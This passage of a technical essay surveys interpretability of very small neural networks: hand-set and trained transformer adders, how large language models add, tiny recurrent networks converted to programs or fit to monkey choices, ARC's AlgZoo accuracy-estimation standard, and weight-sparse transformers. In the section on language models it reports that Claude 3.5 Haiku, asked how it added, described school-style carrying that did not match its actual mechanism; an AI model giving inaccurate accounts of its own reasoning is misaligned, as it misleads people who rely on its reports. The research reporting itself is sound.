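| Answer digit, from the right | Digits in the column | Their sum | s − o for the previous column | Carry in | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9 and 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
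| 2nd | 9 and 0 | 9 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 3rd to 10th | 9 and 0 | 9 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 11th | 0 and 0 | 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 1 |

The carry crosses all ten columns, although each step uses only the current column and the one before it. The network uses the answer written so far as its memory.

The 36-parameter adder uses a different algorithm. It writes the sum from the first digit to the last. Its attention weights shrink by a factor of ten from one digit to the next, so the head's output is in effect the sum of both numbers, stored as a single value. At each step, the network picks the largest digit that fits into what remains of the sum. This design needs 64-bit floating-point numbers because 32-bit ones hold only about seven decimal digits. The two adders compute the same function, but studying one would not reveal how the other adds.

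### MicroAdder: digits on an arc

MicroAdder is more interesting for the question of what large models do, because training set its weights. Its internal vectors have five numbers, two for the digit and three for the position. The parameters are divided as follows:

| Part of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Arc that holds the ten digits (radius, starting angle, step) | 3 |
| Position codes of the equals sign and the 11th answer digit | 6 |
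| Queries and keys, including one rotation angle | 13 |
| Output of the attention head | 10 |
| Input to the two hidden units | 10 |
| One matrix with three uses | 10 |
| Normalisation, which rescales the vectors | 5 |
| **Total** | **57** |

The digits 0 to 9 lie 7.7° apart on a circle of radius 11.07, so they span an arc of 69.3°. The curve matters in the last step, where the network scores each digit by the dot product of the digit's vector with a two-number summary of the final state. If the digits were on a straight line, the score would rise or fall steadily from 0 to 9, and no digit in between could have the highest score. On an arc, each digit has the highest score for some direction of the final state. Several of the hand-set entries use a parabola for the same purpose.

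Attention depends only on position. Column i has the code

(3.5 cos 36°i, 3.5 sin 36°i, 0.15i)

in both inputs and in the answer. Queries and keys come from the same matrix, which by itself would make attention between two positions symmetric. One extra parameter rotates the queries by 28° relative to the keys. In the 67-parameter version, as *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains, a similar rotation directs attention one column ahead, so that the position of the digit just written gathers information about the next column.

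The digits don't affect the attention weights, so the head can only average, as in Pizza, and 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 give midpoints in the same direction from the centre of the circle. The head's output matrix has rank one, so what it adds to each position is a single number times a fixed vector.

### Two units for the carry

The feed-forward layer has two hidden units, and Zarechnev reports that they detect carries. With one unit, training failed, and the network got only about 60% of individual tokens right.

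A calculation shows why one unit could be too few. Suppose that attention gives the previous column a tenth of the current column's weight. Together with the digit just written, which is already in the network's internal vector, this would make the following number available:

t = s + (s′ − o)/10

Here s is the current column's sum, s′ is the previous column's sum, and o is the digit written for the previous column. By the equation for the five-parameter adder, the fraction equals the carry or is 0.1 below it. So t is almost exactly the column's total including the carry, and the network then only has to subtract 10 if the total is 10 or more.

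A single hidden unit can't do this, because its output is roughly a ramp, which is zero up to some point and then keeps rising. The subtraction needs a step, which rises and then stays level, and the difference between two ramps is a step. In the long-carry example, t is 10 for the first two digits, 9.9 for the next eight and 0.9 for the last. The subtraction turns these into 0, −0.1 and 0.9, which round to 0, 0 and 1. For 9,999,999,999 + 0, t would be 9 in each of the ten columns, so the network would write ten nines. In those columns, the two sums differ only in whether t is 9 or at least 9.9.

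This is a reconstruction from the architecture, and the trained weights may well do something messier. But Ziming Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* gives some reason to think training can find the weights described here. It replaces attention with short convolutions, which combine neighbouring columns using learned weights. The weights in the first layer came out in a ratio of roughly 1 to 10 to 100.

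(Liu also calculated that a network limited to three columns could reach 99.5% accuracy, enough for the board. That appears to be the accuracy per digit. About 3.6% of whole sums would contain an error, which is too many.)

### The last ten parameters changed the solution

Zarechnev cut the network from 67 parameters to 57 by using one matrix for three jobs: preparing the values for the attention head, writing the hidden units' results back into the main vector, and translating the final vector for scoring. Zarechnev writes that this forced the network into a "qualitatively different solution". In the 67-parameter network, normalisation amplified one of the two digit dimensions about 16 times as much as the other. In the 57-parameter network, it amplified them almost equally and instead strongly amplified the part of the position code that rises steadily from column to column.

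Zarechnev adds that the smaller network passes the carry through the digits it has already written. The paper's introduction instead describes a network that cannot use its earlier outputs and must work out the carry by looking ahead at the input digits. But the network writes the last digit first, so all the lower digits of the answer are available to it when it writes the next one. Passing the carry through the written digits is therefore the more plausible mechanism for the 57-parameter network.

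The evidence that sharing the matrix caused the change is weak. Zarechnev compares one run of each size, with different random seeds, and two runs of the same size might also have differed. In the project's code repository, Zarechnev (user name evindor) calls the write-up "not a real scientific paper, its a weekend project". If the account is right, though, it weakens the case for using minimal networks as a guide to larger ones. Both networks are tiny, have nearly the same architecture and answer every test sum correctly, yet an explanation of how one carries would be wrong for the other.

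Two restrictions, a single set of normalisation weights for the whole network and a rank-one attention output, failed at width 6 but worked at width 5, although one would expect a restriction that ruins a larger network to ruin a smaller one too. Zarechnev therefore had to test every restriction again at each size. This makes it hard to say that any trained network is the smallest, because the next reduction may depend on a combination that has already failed at another size.

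### Why training needs more parameters than the solution

Zarechnev compared the trained network's 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 in the hand-set adders of the time, and attributed the difference to "not knowing the solution in advance". The trained network was 1.43 times as large as the 40-parameter adder, 5.7 times as large as the ten-parameter adder from April, and more than 11 times as large as the five-parameter one.

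The discoverability gap has grown a great deal, but only because the hand-set networks got smaller. These networks also use quite different designs from MicroAdder. Nobody seems to have established how few parameters MicroAdder's design would need with hand-set weights, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to training and how much to the design.

There are still good reasons to expect a gap. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. The five-parameter adder's sigmoid is so steep that it is practically flat on both sides of the threshold, so if the threshold started in the wrong place, a small change would hardly affect the error. With a gentler curve, small changes have more effect, but other weights are needed to make up for the curve's imprecision. Zarechnev lists such softer thresholds among the reasons for the extra parameters.

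*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* doubts that training could find its 36-parameter design, partly because the very large output scores would make training unstable. Liu estimated that about ten parameters should be enough in theory, three for the convolution and the rest for a few ReLU units. The trained network needed 181, which Liu says is because the ratio of 1 to 10 to 100 is hard to learn, and because a ReLU unit that starts with an unlucky weight may output zero for every input and never recover.

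Training also has to include difficult cases, such as long carries, which are rare in random sums. Zarechnev therefore began with 80% carry-heavy examples and steadily reduced their share to zero. With the earlier schedule, which began at 30% and reduced the share once accuracy was high, about one seed in ten succeeded with 75 parameters. With the new schedule, all three seeds succeeded with 74. Three runs are too few to show that it always works, since a method that succeeds half the time would succeed in all three runs one time in eight. But the success rate is very unlikely to still be one in ten. Zarechnev names only one working seed for the 57-parameter version.

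The better schedule changed what training could find, but not what the network could represent.

Springer and Kenyon (2020) had already found the same thing for a task unrelated to arithmetic. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, they trained small convolutional networks on Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. A step is easy to compute, because a cell will be alive exactly when twice its number of live neighbours, plus 1 if the cell itself is alive, equals 5, 6 or 7.

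Springer and Kenyon showed that a network with 2n + 1 layers can compute n steps of the game. But when they trained networks of this minimal size from random weights, the networks rarely learned the rule. They needed substantially more parameters to learn it reliably. In networks close to the minimum, changing the sign of a single starting weight could determine whether training succeeded. Training on grids with one particular density of live cells made success much more likely.

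They interpret this in terms of lottery tickets. On this view, many of the extra parameters help in finding the solution but not in running it. This fits Mozer and Smolensky's success in trimming larger networks.

### How language models add

Large language models have far more parameters than they need for addition, so there is no reason to expect them to use the most compact method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They replaced its feed-forward layers with an approximation whose units are easier to interpret, traced which units influenced which, and checked the result by changing the activity of units in the original model.

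They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, at roughly 92. The other works out the last digit with units that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The model combines the two into 95. This works because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate only has to be within about five of the answer. There is no separate step for the carry, because the estimate already includes it. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the usual school method of carrying the one.

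Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three smaller models represent the numbers themselves. They found that the internal vector for a number a is close to a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

One component grows with the number while the others trace circles, so the shape is a kind of helix. The circle with a period of 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with a period of 100 gives a rough position between 0 and 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models combine the helices of the two inputs into the helix of their sum, using a version of the Clock algorithm. They did not establish exactly how the feed-forward layers do this.

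Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), found a less orderly mechanism in models including Llama 3 8B. They identified many feed-forward units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an input within a certain range or an answer with a certain remainder, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. No single unit is precise enough to pick out the right answer, but more units support it than support any other answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both a general algorithm and memorised answers.

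These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. For example, a unit that raises the score of every answer ending in 5 is one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but its response is also periodic, repeating every 10, and Lindsey and colleagues would count it as part of the last-digit path. The three groups studied different models at different levels of detail, much as Clock, Pizza and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem describe similar networks at different levels. The groups do disagree about whether a collection of such units should be called an algorithm.

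All three concentrated on numbers short enough to be a single token. With longer numbers, carries become a serious problem for a model that writes the leftmost digit first, because it must choose each digit before it has written anything about the columns to the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that the language models they tested look only one digit ahead. That is enough if the next column adds up to 8 or less, or to 10 or more, but not if it adds up to 9, and the models failed in precisely those cases.

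### What the tiny adders have in common with the large models

Tiny adders and large language models both place numbers on a smooth curve. In both, attention brings the inputs together and feed-forward units do much of the remaining computation. The hand-set five-parameter adder is especially close to the language models in that its score for each digit has a period of 10, like one of the circles in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix.

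The trained adder, MicroAdder, is less similar to a language model. It places the digits on an arc that covers less than a fifth of a circle, with 0 and 9 at opposite ends, so the arc doesn't give the remainder after dividing by 10, as a circle with a period of 10 would. The arc is curved because the network has to distinguish ten digits using vectors of two numbers, a constraint that a language model with thousands of dimensions doesn't have. The resemblance to a helix is therefore probably superficial, and someone who started with MicroAdder would not have predicted the circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 in language models.

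The tiny adders also lack the estimate of the answer's overall size, except for the 36-parameter one, which computes the exact total. They have no redundancy either. MicroAdder has two hidden units, and a design with only one could not learn the task, whereas many of the units in Nikankin and colleagues' models support the same answer.

None of the studies of large models found the step that the five-parameter adder depends on, subtracting the digit just written from the previous column's sum. This may be due more to how the numbers are formatted than to the size of the models. The step works only if the network writes the last digit first and sees each digit as a separate token. Language models usually write the first digit first and often read several digits as one token. If a model writes the answer to 36 + 59 as a single token, for example, it has no previously written digit to subtract.

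Their training data also differ. MicroAdder was trained only on sums, most of which at first had carries chosen to be difficult. A language model is trained on sums scattered through ordinary text, where most numbers are short and a nearly right answer still reduces the training error if it makes the correct token more likely. Rough rules are a reasonable way to do well on such data, but they are much less likely to meet a requirement of 99% accuracy on ten-digit addition.

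A fairer comparison would keep the format fixed and vary the network's size. One could train networks of many widths on sums with separate digits, last digit first, and test whether they all compute s − o for the previous column. One could also train tiny networks on two-digit sums with whole numbers as tokens, and test whether they develop one path that estimates the sum's size and another that computes its last digit. If they did, the format would explain most of the difference between MicroAdder and Claude 3.5 Haiku. If only large networks developed the two paths, network size would matter.

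Large models probably have enough room for exact arithmetic, even though they lack it. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes how Claude Code wrote small programs directly into weights and attached them to small language models without changing the models' own weights. One of these programs, a calculator, raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. An exact mechanism evidently fits alongside a language model, but the models' own training had not produced one.

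## Recurrent networks with a few units: how readable they are

The five-parameter adder's only memory is the digits it has already written. A recurrent network keeps its memory in a short list of numbers called the hidden state. It reads its input one item at a time, and after each item it uses the same weights to compute a new hidden state from the old one and the item.

If the hidden state has only one or two numbers, one can plot the network's entire memory, much as with the plus-sign transformer. This sometimes makes the network easy to understand. But researchers have studied one recurrent network with 432 parameters for a long time and still can't explain it to their own satisfaction.

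### Turning a network into a program

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to read small recurrent networks automatically. Their method, MIPS, trains recurrent networks on a task, looks for the smallest one that works, and converts it into a short Python program. They tested it on 62 tasks with lists of bits or integers, such as adding two binary numbers or reporting the largest number so far.

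The networks have the form

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

where x is the input, h the hidden state and y the output, and f and g are small feed-forward networks. Five whole numbers describe the shape of such a network: the size of the hidden state (up to 128), and the width (up to 256) and depth (up to 3) of both f and g. This allows about 75 million shapes. MIPS puts them all in one long order, in which having fewer layers matters most and a smaller hidden state matters more than narrower layers. It trains five networks of a given shape with different random seeds, and jumps ahead in the order until one of the five gets every test example right. Then it searches backwards, halving the interval each time, for the earliest shape that works.

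The conversion has three steps:

1. **Simplify the weights.** Many different weights produce the same behaviour. For example, if f is linear, one can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the other weights. MIPS uses this freedom to choose a version in which many weights are 0 or 1, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
2. **Make the hidden state discrete.** MIPS collects the hidden states from all training examples and looks for clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, and a regular grid can stand for integers. Hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for instance, all equal 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS replaces them with those integers.
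3. **Find formulas.** The functions f and g are now lookup tables. MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces each table and puts the formulas into a loop.

For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. With c and d as the current bits of the two numbers, the program is

output = carry XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

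This is the column addition taught in school, done in binary. Michaud and colleagues translated the program into Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, and proved that it adds any two ten-bit numbers. They could also have tested every pair, since there are only about a million. The recurrent network stores the carry, whereas the five-parameter adder recalculates it for each column.

*Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) constructs networks whose hidden states fall into the same four regions. The regions have some space between them, so the weights can change a little without changing the result. This should make such solutions fairly easy to find by training.

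### Thirty small networks that MIPS could not read

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS's 30 failures are more interesting, because Michaud and colleagues had left out every task that their networks couldn't learn. In each of these cases they had a working network, often a very small one, but MIPS failed to convert it into a correct program.

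They give two main reasons. In some networks the clusters were slightly blurred, so the lookup table had a few wrong entries. A person could still see the rule in such a table, but the formula search needs every entry to be right. Other networks, such as those that report the most frequent number so far, store information in continuous quantities instead of discrete states.

The formula search's limited vocabulary may also explain some of MIPS's failures. The network that computes the largest number so far has one number in its hidden state and two ReLU units. (The published table of sizes seems to have the labels for f and g swapped. Taken literally, it gives this network a linear update, which can't compute a maximum.) It is hard to imagine a more readable network, yet MIPS failed on it. The formula search stops at six symbols and has no operation for the larger of two numbers. The formula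 (a + b + |a − b|)/2 gives the maximum, but it exceeds six symbols and uses division, which the search doesn't include.

### Small networks that rely on rounding

Some of the networks that MIPS did convert work in an odd way. The OR of two bits is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The search found a network for it with one hidden number and no ReLU units. Such a network can only scale and add its inputs, and OR is not a function of that kind. The closest it can get is

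y = 0.25 + 0.5(c + d)

This gives 0.25 for two zeros, 0.75 for a single 1, and 1.25 for two ones. These round to the correct answers, 0, 1 and 1. Every output is off by 0.25, and under the loss that Michaud and colleagues used, ½ log(1 + error²), an error of 0.25 gives 0.0303, exactly the loss they report. So the network almost certainly computes a weighted sum, which the accuracy test then rounds to the correct answer.

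The network for AND has the same loss and presumably the same trick. Its program is correct but hard to read. One formula has six clauses and refers to the previous hidden state, although the AND of two bits doesn't depend on earlier bits. This is because the program has two interchangeable codes for "exactly one of the bits is 1" and uses the previous state to choose between them.

The search's measure of size also matters. It accepts any number of ReLU units to save one hidden number, so it can choose a much larger network for an easier task. For the parity of the last two bits (whether their sum is odd), it chose one hidden number and 229 units, or roughly 920 parameters. For the parity of the last three bits, which is harder, it chose two hidden numbers and five units, or about 35 parameters.

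Training adds its own distortions. Keeping a running total modulo 7 took four hidden numbers, while doing so modulo 8 took 67. If the inputs are smaller than the modulus, one hidden number and three ReLU units are enough for either. With s as the old total plus the new input, the update modulo 8 is

new total = ReLU(s) − 8·ReLU(s − 7) + 8·ReLU(s − 8)

For s = 9 this gives 9 − 16 + 8 = 1. As with the tiny adders, the discoverability gap is large, and with only five attempts per shape, some of these "smallest" networks are probably far from the minimum.

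### Fitting a monkey's choices

With MIPS, the researchers knew the right program in advance. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses small recurrent networks to predict which option an animal or a person will choose next, a task where nobody knows the rule.

In one of their tasks, two monkeys repeatedly chose between two options. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and at some point the two swapped without warning. Psychologists usually describe such behaviour with short formulas. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning model, the animal has a value Q for each option and moves the chosen option's value towards the reward r, which is 1 or 0:

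Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + α(r − Q(chosen))

Here α is the learning rate. A Bayesian model instead tracks the probability that a given option is currently the better one.

Ji-An and colleagues trained a separate network for each animal and gave it the animal's last choice and the outcome of that choice. The networks used gated recurrent units, a common design that computes how much of the old state to keep. In every animal dataset, the best networks predicted choices on held-out trials better than any of the more than 30 standard models. Networks with two units were best for the monkeys, and networks with four were best for mice on a harder task. A network with a given number of units also predicted choices better than every standard model with the same number of changing variables. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was sometimes modest.

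These networks remember few variables but have many parameters. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with two to ten for a standard model, and it needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the standard model. The human participants had completed only 150 to 200 trials each, so Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on everyone's choices and then trained a small network for each person to imitate the large one. Networks with 5 to 20 units fit people's choices best, although two to four units were enough to outperform standard models with the same number of variables.

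### Reading the curves

With a single unit, the hidden state amounts to the current preference between the two options:

L = log(P(option 1) / P(option 2))

L measures the animal's preference and is zero if the animal is indifferent. For each combination of choice and reward, Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in L after a trial against its value before the trial. Where a curve crosses zero, another trial with the same choice and reward doesn't change the preference.

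In the network for one of the monkeys, unrewarded choices pulled L towards zero, as they do in reinforcement learning. In a Bayesian model, a failure would count as evidence for the other option and push the preference past zero. The curves also bent in ways that no standard model predicted, which means the monkey's learning rate depended on its current preference.

With two units, the plot becomes a plane with arrows that show where each outcome moves the state. The arrows for unrewarded trials led to an unexpected rule. The value of the chosen option moved towards the other option's value instead of towards zero:

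Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + α₀(Q(other) − Q(chosen))

Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.8 and the other 0.6, and both learning rates are 0.5. After a failure, the standard rule lowers 0.8 to 0.4, so the monkey now prefers the other option. The new rule lowers it only to 0.7, so the monkey keeps its preference. Under the new rule, failures alone can make the monkey indifferent between the two options but can't make it prefer the other one.

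Ji-An and colleagues then added this rule to an ordinary reinforcement learning model. The modified model outperformed models with the usual kind of forgetting and nearly matched the two-unit network. This is probably the best use of a minimal network among the cases so far. The network had dozens of parameters and was not itself the explanation, but it was small enough to plot, and plotting it led them to a one-line rule.

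### A good fit and the brain

Ji-An and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that followed known rules. The networks predicted the agents' choices as well as the true rule did, and the best network had as many units as the rule had variables. If a monkey's choices followed one of these rules, the method would probably find that rule.

That still leaves open how the brain produces the choices. Two groups of neurons could each track the value of one option, or one group could track the sum of the two values and the other the difference. Either arrangement could produce exactly the same behaviour, for the same reason that MIPS can multiply a hidden state by a matrix without changing the output. Only recordings from neurons could distinguish them, and Ji-An and colleagues mention that their approach may predict neural activity in future. The number of units also doesn't show how many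 things the brain tracks. If two variables are enough to predict a monkey's choices, its brain may still track many others that don't affect those choices.

Some kinds of fit are better evidence of the right mechanism than others, though. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish whose true connections are known, and scores models separately on predicting activity and on recovering the mechanism. It assumes that accurate predictions for a kind of stimulus absent from the training data are a strong sign of the right mechanism. The monkey networks had a fairly easy test by comparison, because the held-out trials came from the same task as the training trials. A more convincing test would be to train a network on rewards of 70% and 30% and then predict the same monkey's choices with rewards of 90% and 10%.

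The plots can at least rule out some mechanisms. Ji-An and colleagues also studied an artificial agent that had learned a two-step choice task from rewards. The agent's curves looked much more like Bayesian inference, with small deviations that depended on the exact history. Earlier researchers had instead concluded from summary statistics of its choices that it planned ahead using a model of the task.

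### Finding the second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, asks for a much more complete understanding. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

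The smallest of these reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It has two hidden units and 10 parameters: two weights from the input, four between the hidden units, and four to the outputs. There is one output for each position, and the larger output wins. ARC's analysis of the trained network led to a version with hand-set weights that is always right:

new h₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ + x)

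new h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x)

outputs = (h₁ − h₂, h₂ − h₁)

The hidden state starts at (0, 0). If the inputs are 3 and then 5, it becomes (ReLU(3), ReLU(−3)) = (3, 0) after the 3 and (ReLU(−3 + 5), ReLU(3 − 5)) = (2, 0) after the 5. The outputs are (2, −2), so the network picks the first position, where the 3 is. For 5 and then 3, the hidden state goes from (5, 0) to (0, 2), and the outputs are (−2, 2).

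The two units together store one number that can be positive or negative. A ReLU unit can't output a negative value, so h₁ holds the number if it is positive and h₂ holds its absolute value if it is negative. After the first step the number is the first input. After the second step it is the second input minus the first, and its sign gives the answer.

The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights don't match up perfectly, and it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

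### ARC's standard for full understanding

Most people would say that the last few paragraphs explain the network, but ARC wants a test that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. ARC treats an explanation as a way to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples, and judges the estimate in two ways.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced surprise accounting in 2024. This method scores an explanation in bits. Each fact about the weights that the explanation relies on, and that could easily have been otherwise, adds to the total. A fact with a probability of one half adds one bit, and a fact with a probability of 1 in 2,048 adds 11. The total also includes whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy after the explanation.

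For the trained 10-parameter network, the difference between the outputs is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, up to sign. The coefficients are positive but vary between six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. The costs are as follows:

| What the explanation checks | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
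| Which coefficient is larger, in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, in each of the two regions where the inputs can be equal | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights worked this well, finding one would have taken 40 bits. ARC considers it plausible that training did about this much, because it had to make the coefficients almost equal in two regions. That is a reasonable guess, but it means the threshold is only roughly known.

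ARC's other test, which it now uses more, compares an explanation with sampling. Running a network on N random inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy with a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true accuracy. An explanation passes if its estimate is at least as close for the same amount of computation. The explanation of the 10-parameter network passes easily. It gives the network's error rate as about 1 in 13,000 after a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to produce a few errors. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how the Center reorganised its research in 2025 around this goal and the conjecture that some method of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling.

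### Where the explanations run out

The next network has four hidden units, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Even with only 32 parameters, it has so many regions that checking them one by one would not count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to group similar regions. The resulting estimate roughly matches the one from sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, and the analysis led to a version with hand-set weights that is 99.99% accurate.

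Then comes the network with 16 hidden units, which reads ten numbers and has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. Here ARC looked for units with a recognisable function. After rescaling, units 2 and 4 approximately follow

new u₂ = ReLU(u₂ + u₄)

new u₄ = ReLU(x − u₂ − u₄)

Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Units 6 and 7 build on them:

new u₆ = ReLU(u₂ − x)

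new u₇ = ReLU(u₂ + u₄ − x)

For a sequence that starts with 3, 5, 4, the idealised values are:

| Number read | u₂ | u₄ | u₂ + u₄ | u₆ | u₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, adding the current number, 4, to u₇ gives 5, the largest number so far. Adding it to u₆ gives 4, the largest number ignoring the 5. So u₆ provides a leave-one-out maximum, which leaves out the number just before the current one. Comparing the two sums shows that the 5 was the largest and 4 is the second-largest. Unit 1 does the same but leaves out the number two places back.

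ARC extended the leave-one-out idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is 99% accurate. It needs 22 hidden units, while the trained network reaches 95.3% with only 16. In the earlier cases, by contrast, the hand-designed networks were much smaller than any that training could find. The trained network evidently uses some method that needs fewer units, and the leave-one-out design doesn't reveal it.

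ARC could explain five of the 16 units. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections and don't correspond to units in the hand-set network. The five descriptions are approximate, and the errors grow as one unit builds on another.

### Attempts since January 2026

ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Two people posted partial analyses in the comments on ARC's announcement.

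One commenter studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8. Before the current number comes in, the signals to these units are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This sum explained 99.2% of the variation in the signals, though only about 95% for some subsets of the data. The result fits well with ARC's account, because a leave-one-out maximum is the largest number unless that number is the one left out, and then it is the second-largest. The commenter did not explain most of the other units or how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

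Martin Keane analyzed the whole network and found that almost every ablation badly damaged accuracy, so there was little to prune. The hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller shift in the hidden state separates sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. Keane also noticed that the set of active ReLU units is quite stable after a large input, so a single matrix can replace the remaining steps for a given pair of positions.

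Someone asked in a reply whether Keane could use this to estimate accuracy, with correlations derived from the weights instead of observed ones. Keane responded with code that computes the final hidden state from the two largest numbers and their positions, but was not sure this was what the challenge required.

When Keane set every input except the largest two to zero, the network's accuracy rose from 95.3% to 100%. Its mistakes must therefore come from the other eight inputs. Like the circuit for indirect objects, a calculation that ignores those inputs can explain the network's correct answers but not its mistakes.

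No solution seems to have appeared since. ARC has gone on to study estimation problems with random products and to run a public contest on feed-forward networks with random weights. Those networks are untrained, so the contest tests the estimation methods without requiring anyone to find a learned algorithm.

### Is the standard too strict?

For an accuracy of 95.3%, sampling 10,000 random inputs gives a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. Each input takes about 2,900 multiplications, so the whole test takes about 29 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Judged only by the accuracy of its estimate, an explanation that described all 16 units in plain language but was off by one point would fail, and a few hundred samples would do better even though they explain nothing.

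So the standard is too strict a test of whether someone has learned anything about a network. Nobody would have guessed the leave-one-out maxima, and they are a useful hypothesis to test in other networks whether or not they lead to an accuracy estimate. The rule that Ji-An and colleagues found for unrewarded choices would be worth knowing even if it gave a poor estimate of how often a monkey picks the better option.

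An explanation can also meet the standard without being readable. The explanation of the 10-parameter network consists mostly of checking regions one after another. ARC says that its approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". But *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, presents the conjecture about sampling as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, according to its summary. That seems a stretch if a method can satisfy the definition without anyone understanding the result.

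However, ARC has a good reason for its choice. It wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. Sampling is almost useless for this, because if a failure happens once in a billion inputs, 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. An explanation that covers typical behaviour but leaves out the rare exceptions would miss it too, so for this purpose ARC is right to demand that an explanation account for them. The 432-parameter network is an awkward test case, though, because it fails on almost 5% of inputs, and sampling works best when failures are common.

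There may also be no short explanation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes finding sufficiently specific explanations as the main technical risk in ARC's earlier plans, and says there is no simple intuitive reason to expect this to be feasible. The remaining errors of the 432-parameter network could come from hundreds of small mismatches between weights, with no pattern that anyone could summarise.

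ARC argues that we practically have to fully understand these networks before we can fully understand language models, since language models can easily do the same tasks. ARC is right about the difficulty, but a language model may not find the second-largest number in the same way. It can use attention to look back at all ten numbers, whereas the recurrent network has to store everything it may need later in 16 values. That restriction could be part of why the small network is so hard to read.

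A less strict test would be to use an explanation to predict which sequences the network gets wrong. For the 432-parameter network, one could use the best available explanation to pick the sequences most likely to cause an error, then check whether the network fails on many more than 4.7% of them. Unlike estimating overall accuracy, this test would give partial credit to a partial explanation, but an explanation that covered only the network's successes would still fail.

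## Weight-sparse language models pruned to a single task

The 432-parameter recurrent network has only 16 units, most of them with many strong connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained small language models with thousands of units per layer but only a few connections per unit. They hoped this would make the models less likely to pack several functions into one unit. They then searched each model for the smallest part that could do one simple task.

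### Training with nearly all weights at zero

The models are transformers much like GPT-2, trained to predict Python code. A typical one has eight layers and a width of 2,048. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The number it keeps falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A milder restriction allows only a quarter of the units at each point in the network to be active at once.

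A weight-sparse model has to learn a solution that needs few connections, whereas a lottery ticket comes from a network trained with all its connections. This difference seems to matter. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned vision transformers after training and found that their circuits did not become simpler. In DeiT-B, one of these models, the circuits for recognising a class contained 23.4% of the weights before pruning. After pruning removed 70% of the network's weights, the circuits had fewer weights but made up a slightly larger share of those left, and on average they involved more units.

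### A mask that keeps as few nodes as possible

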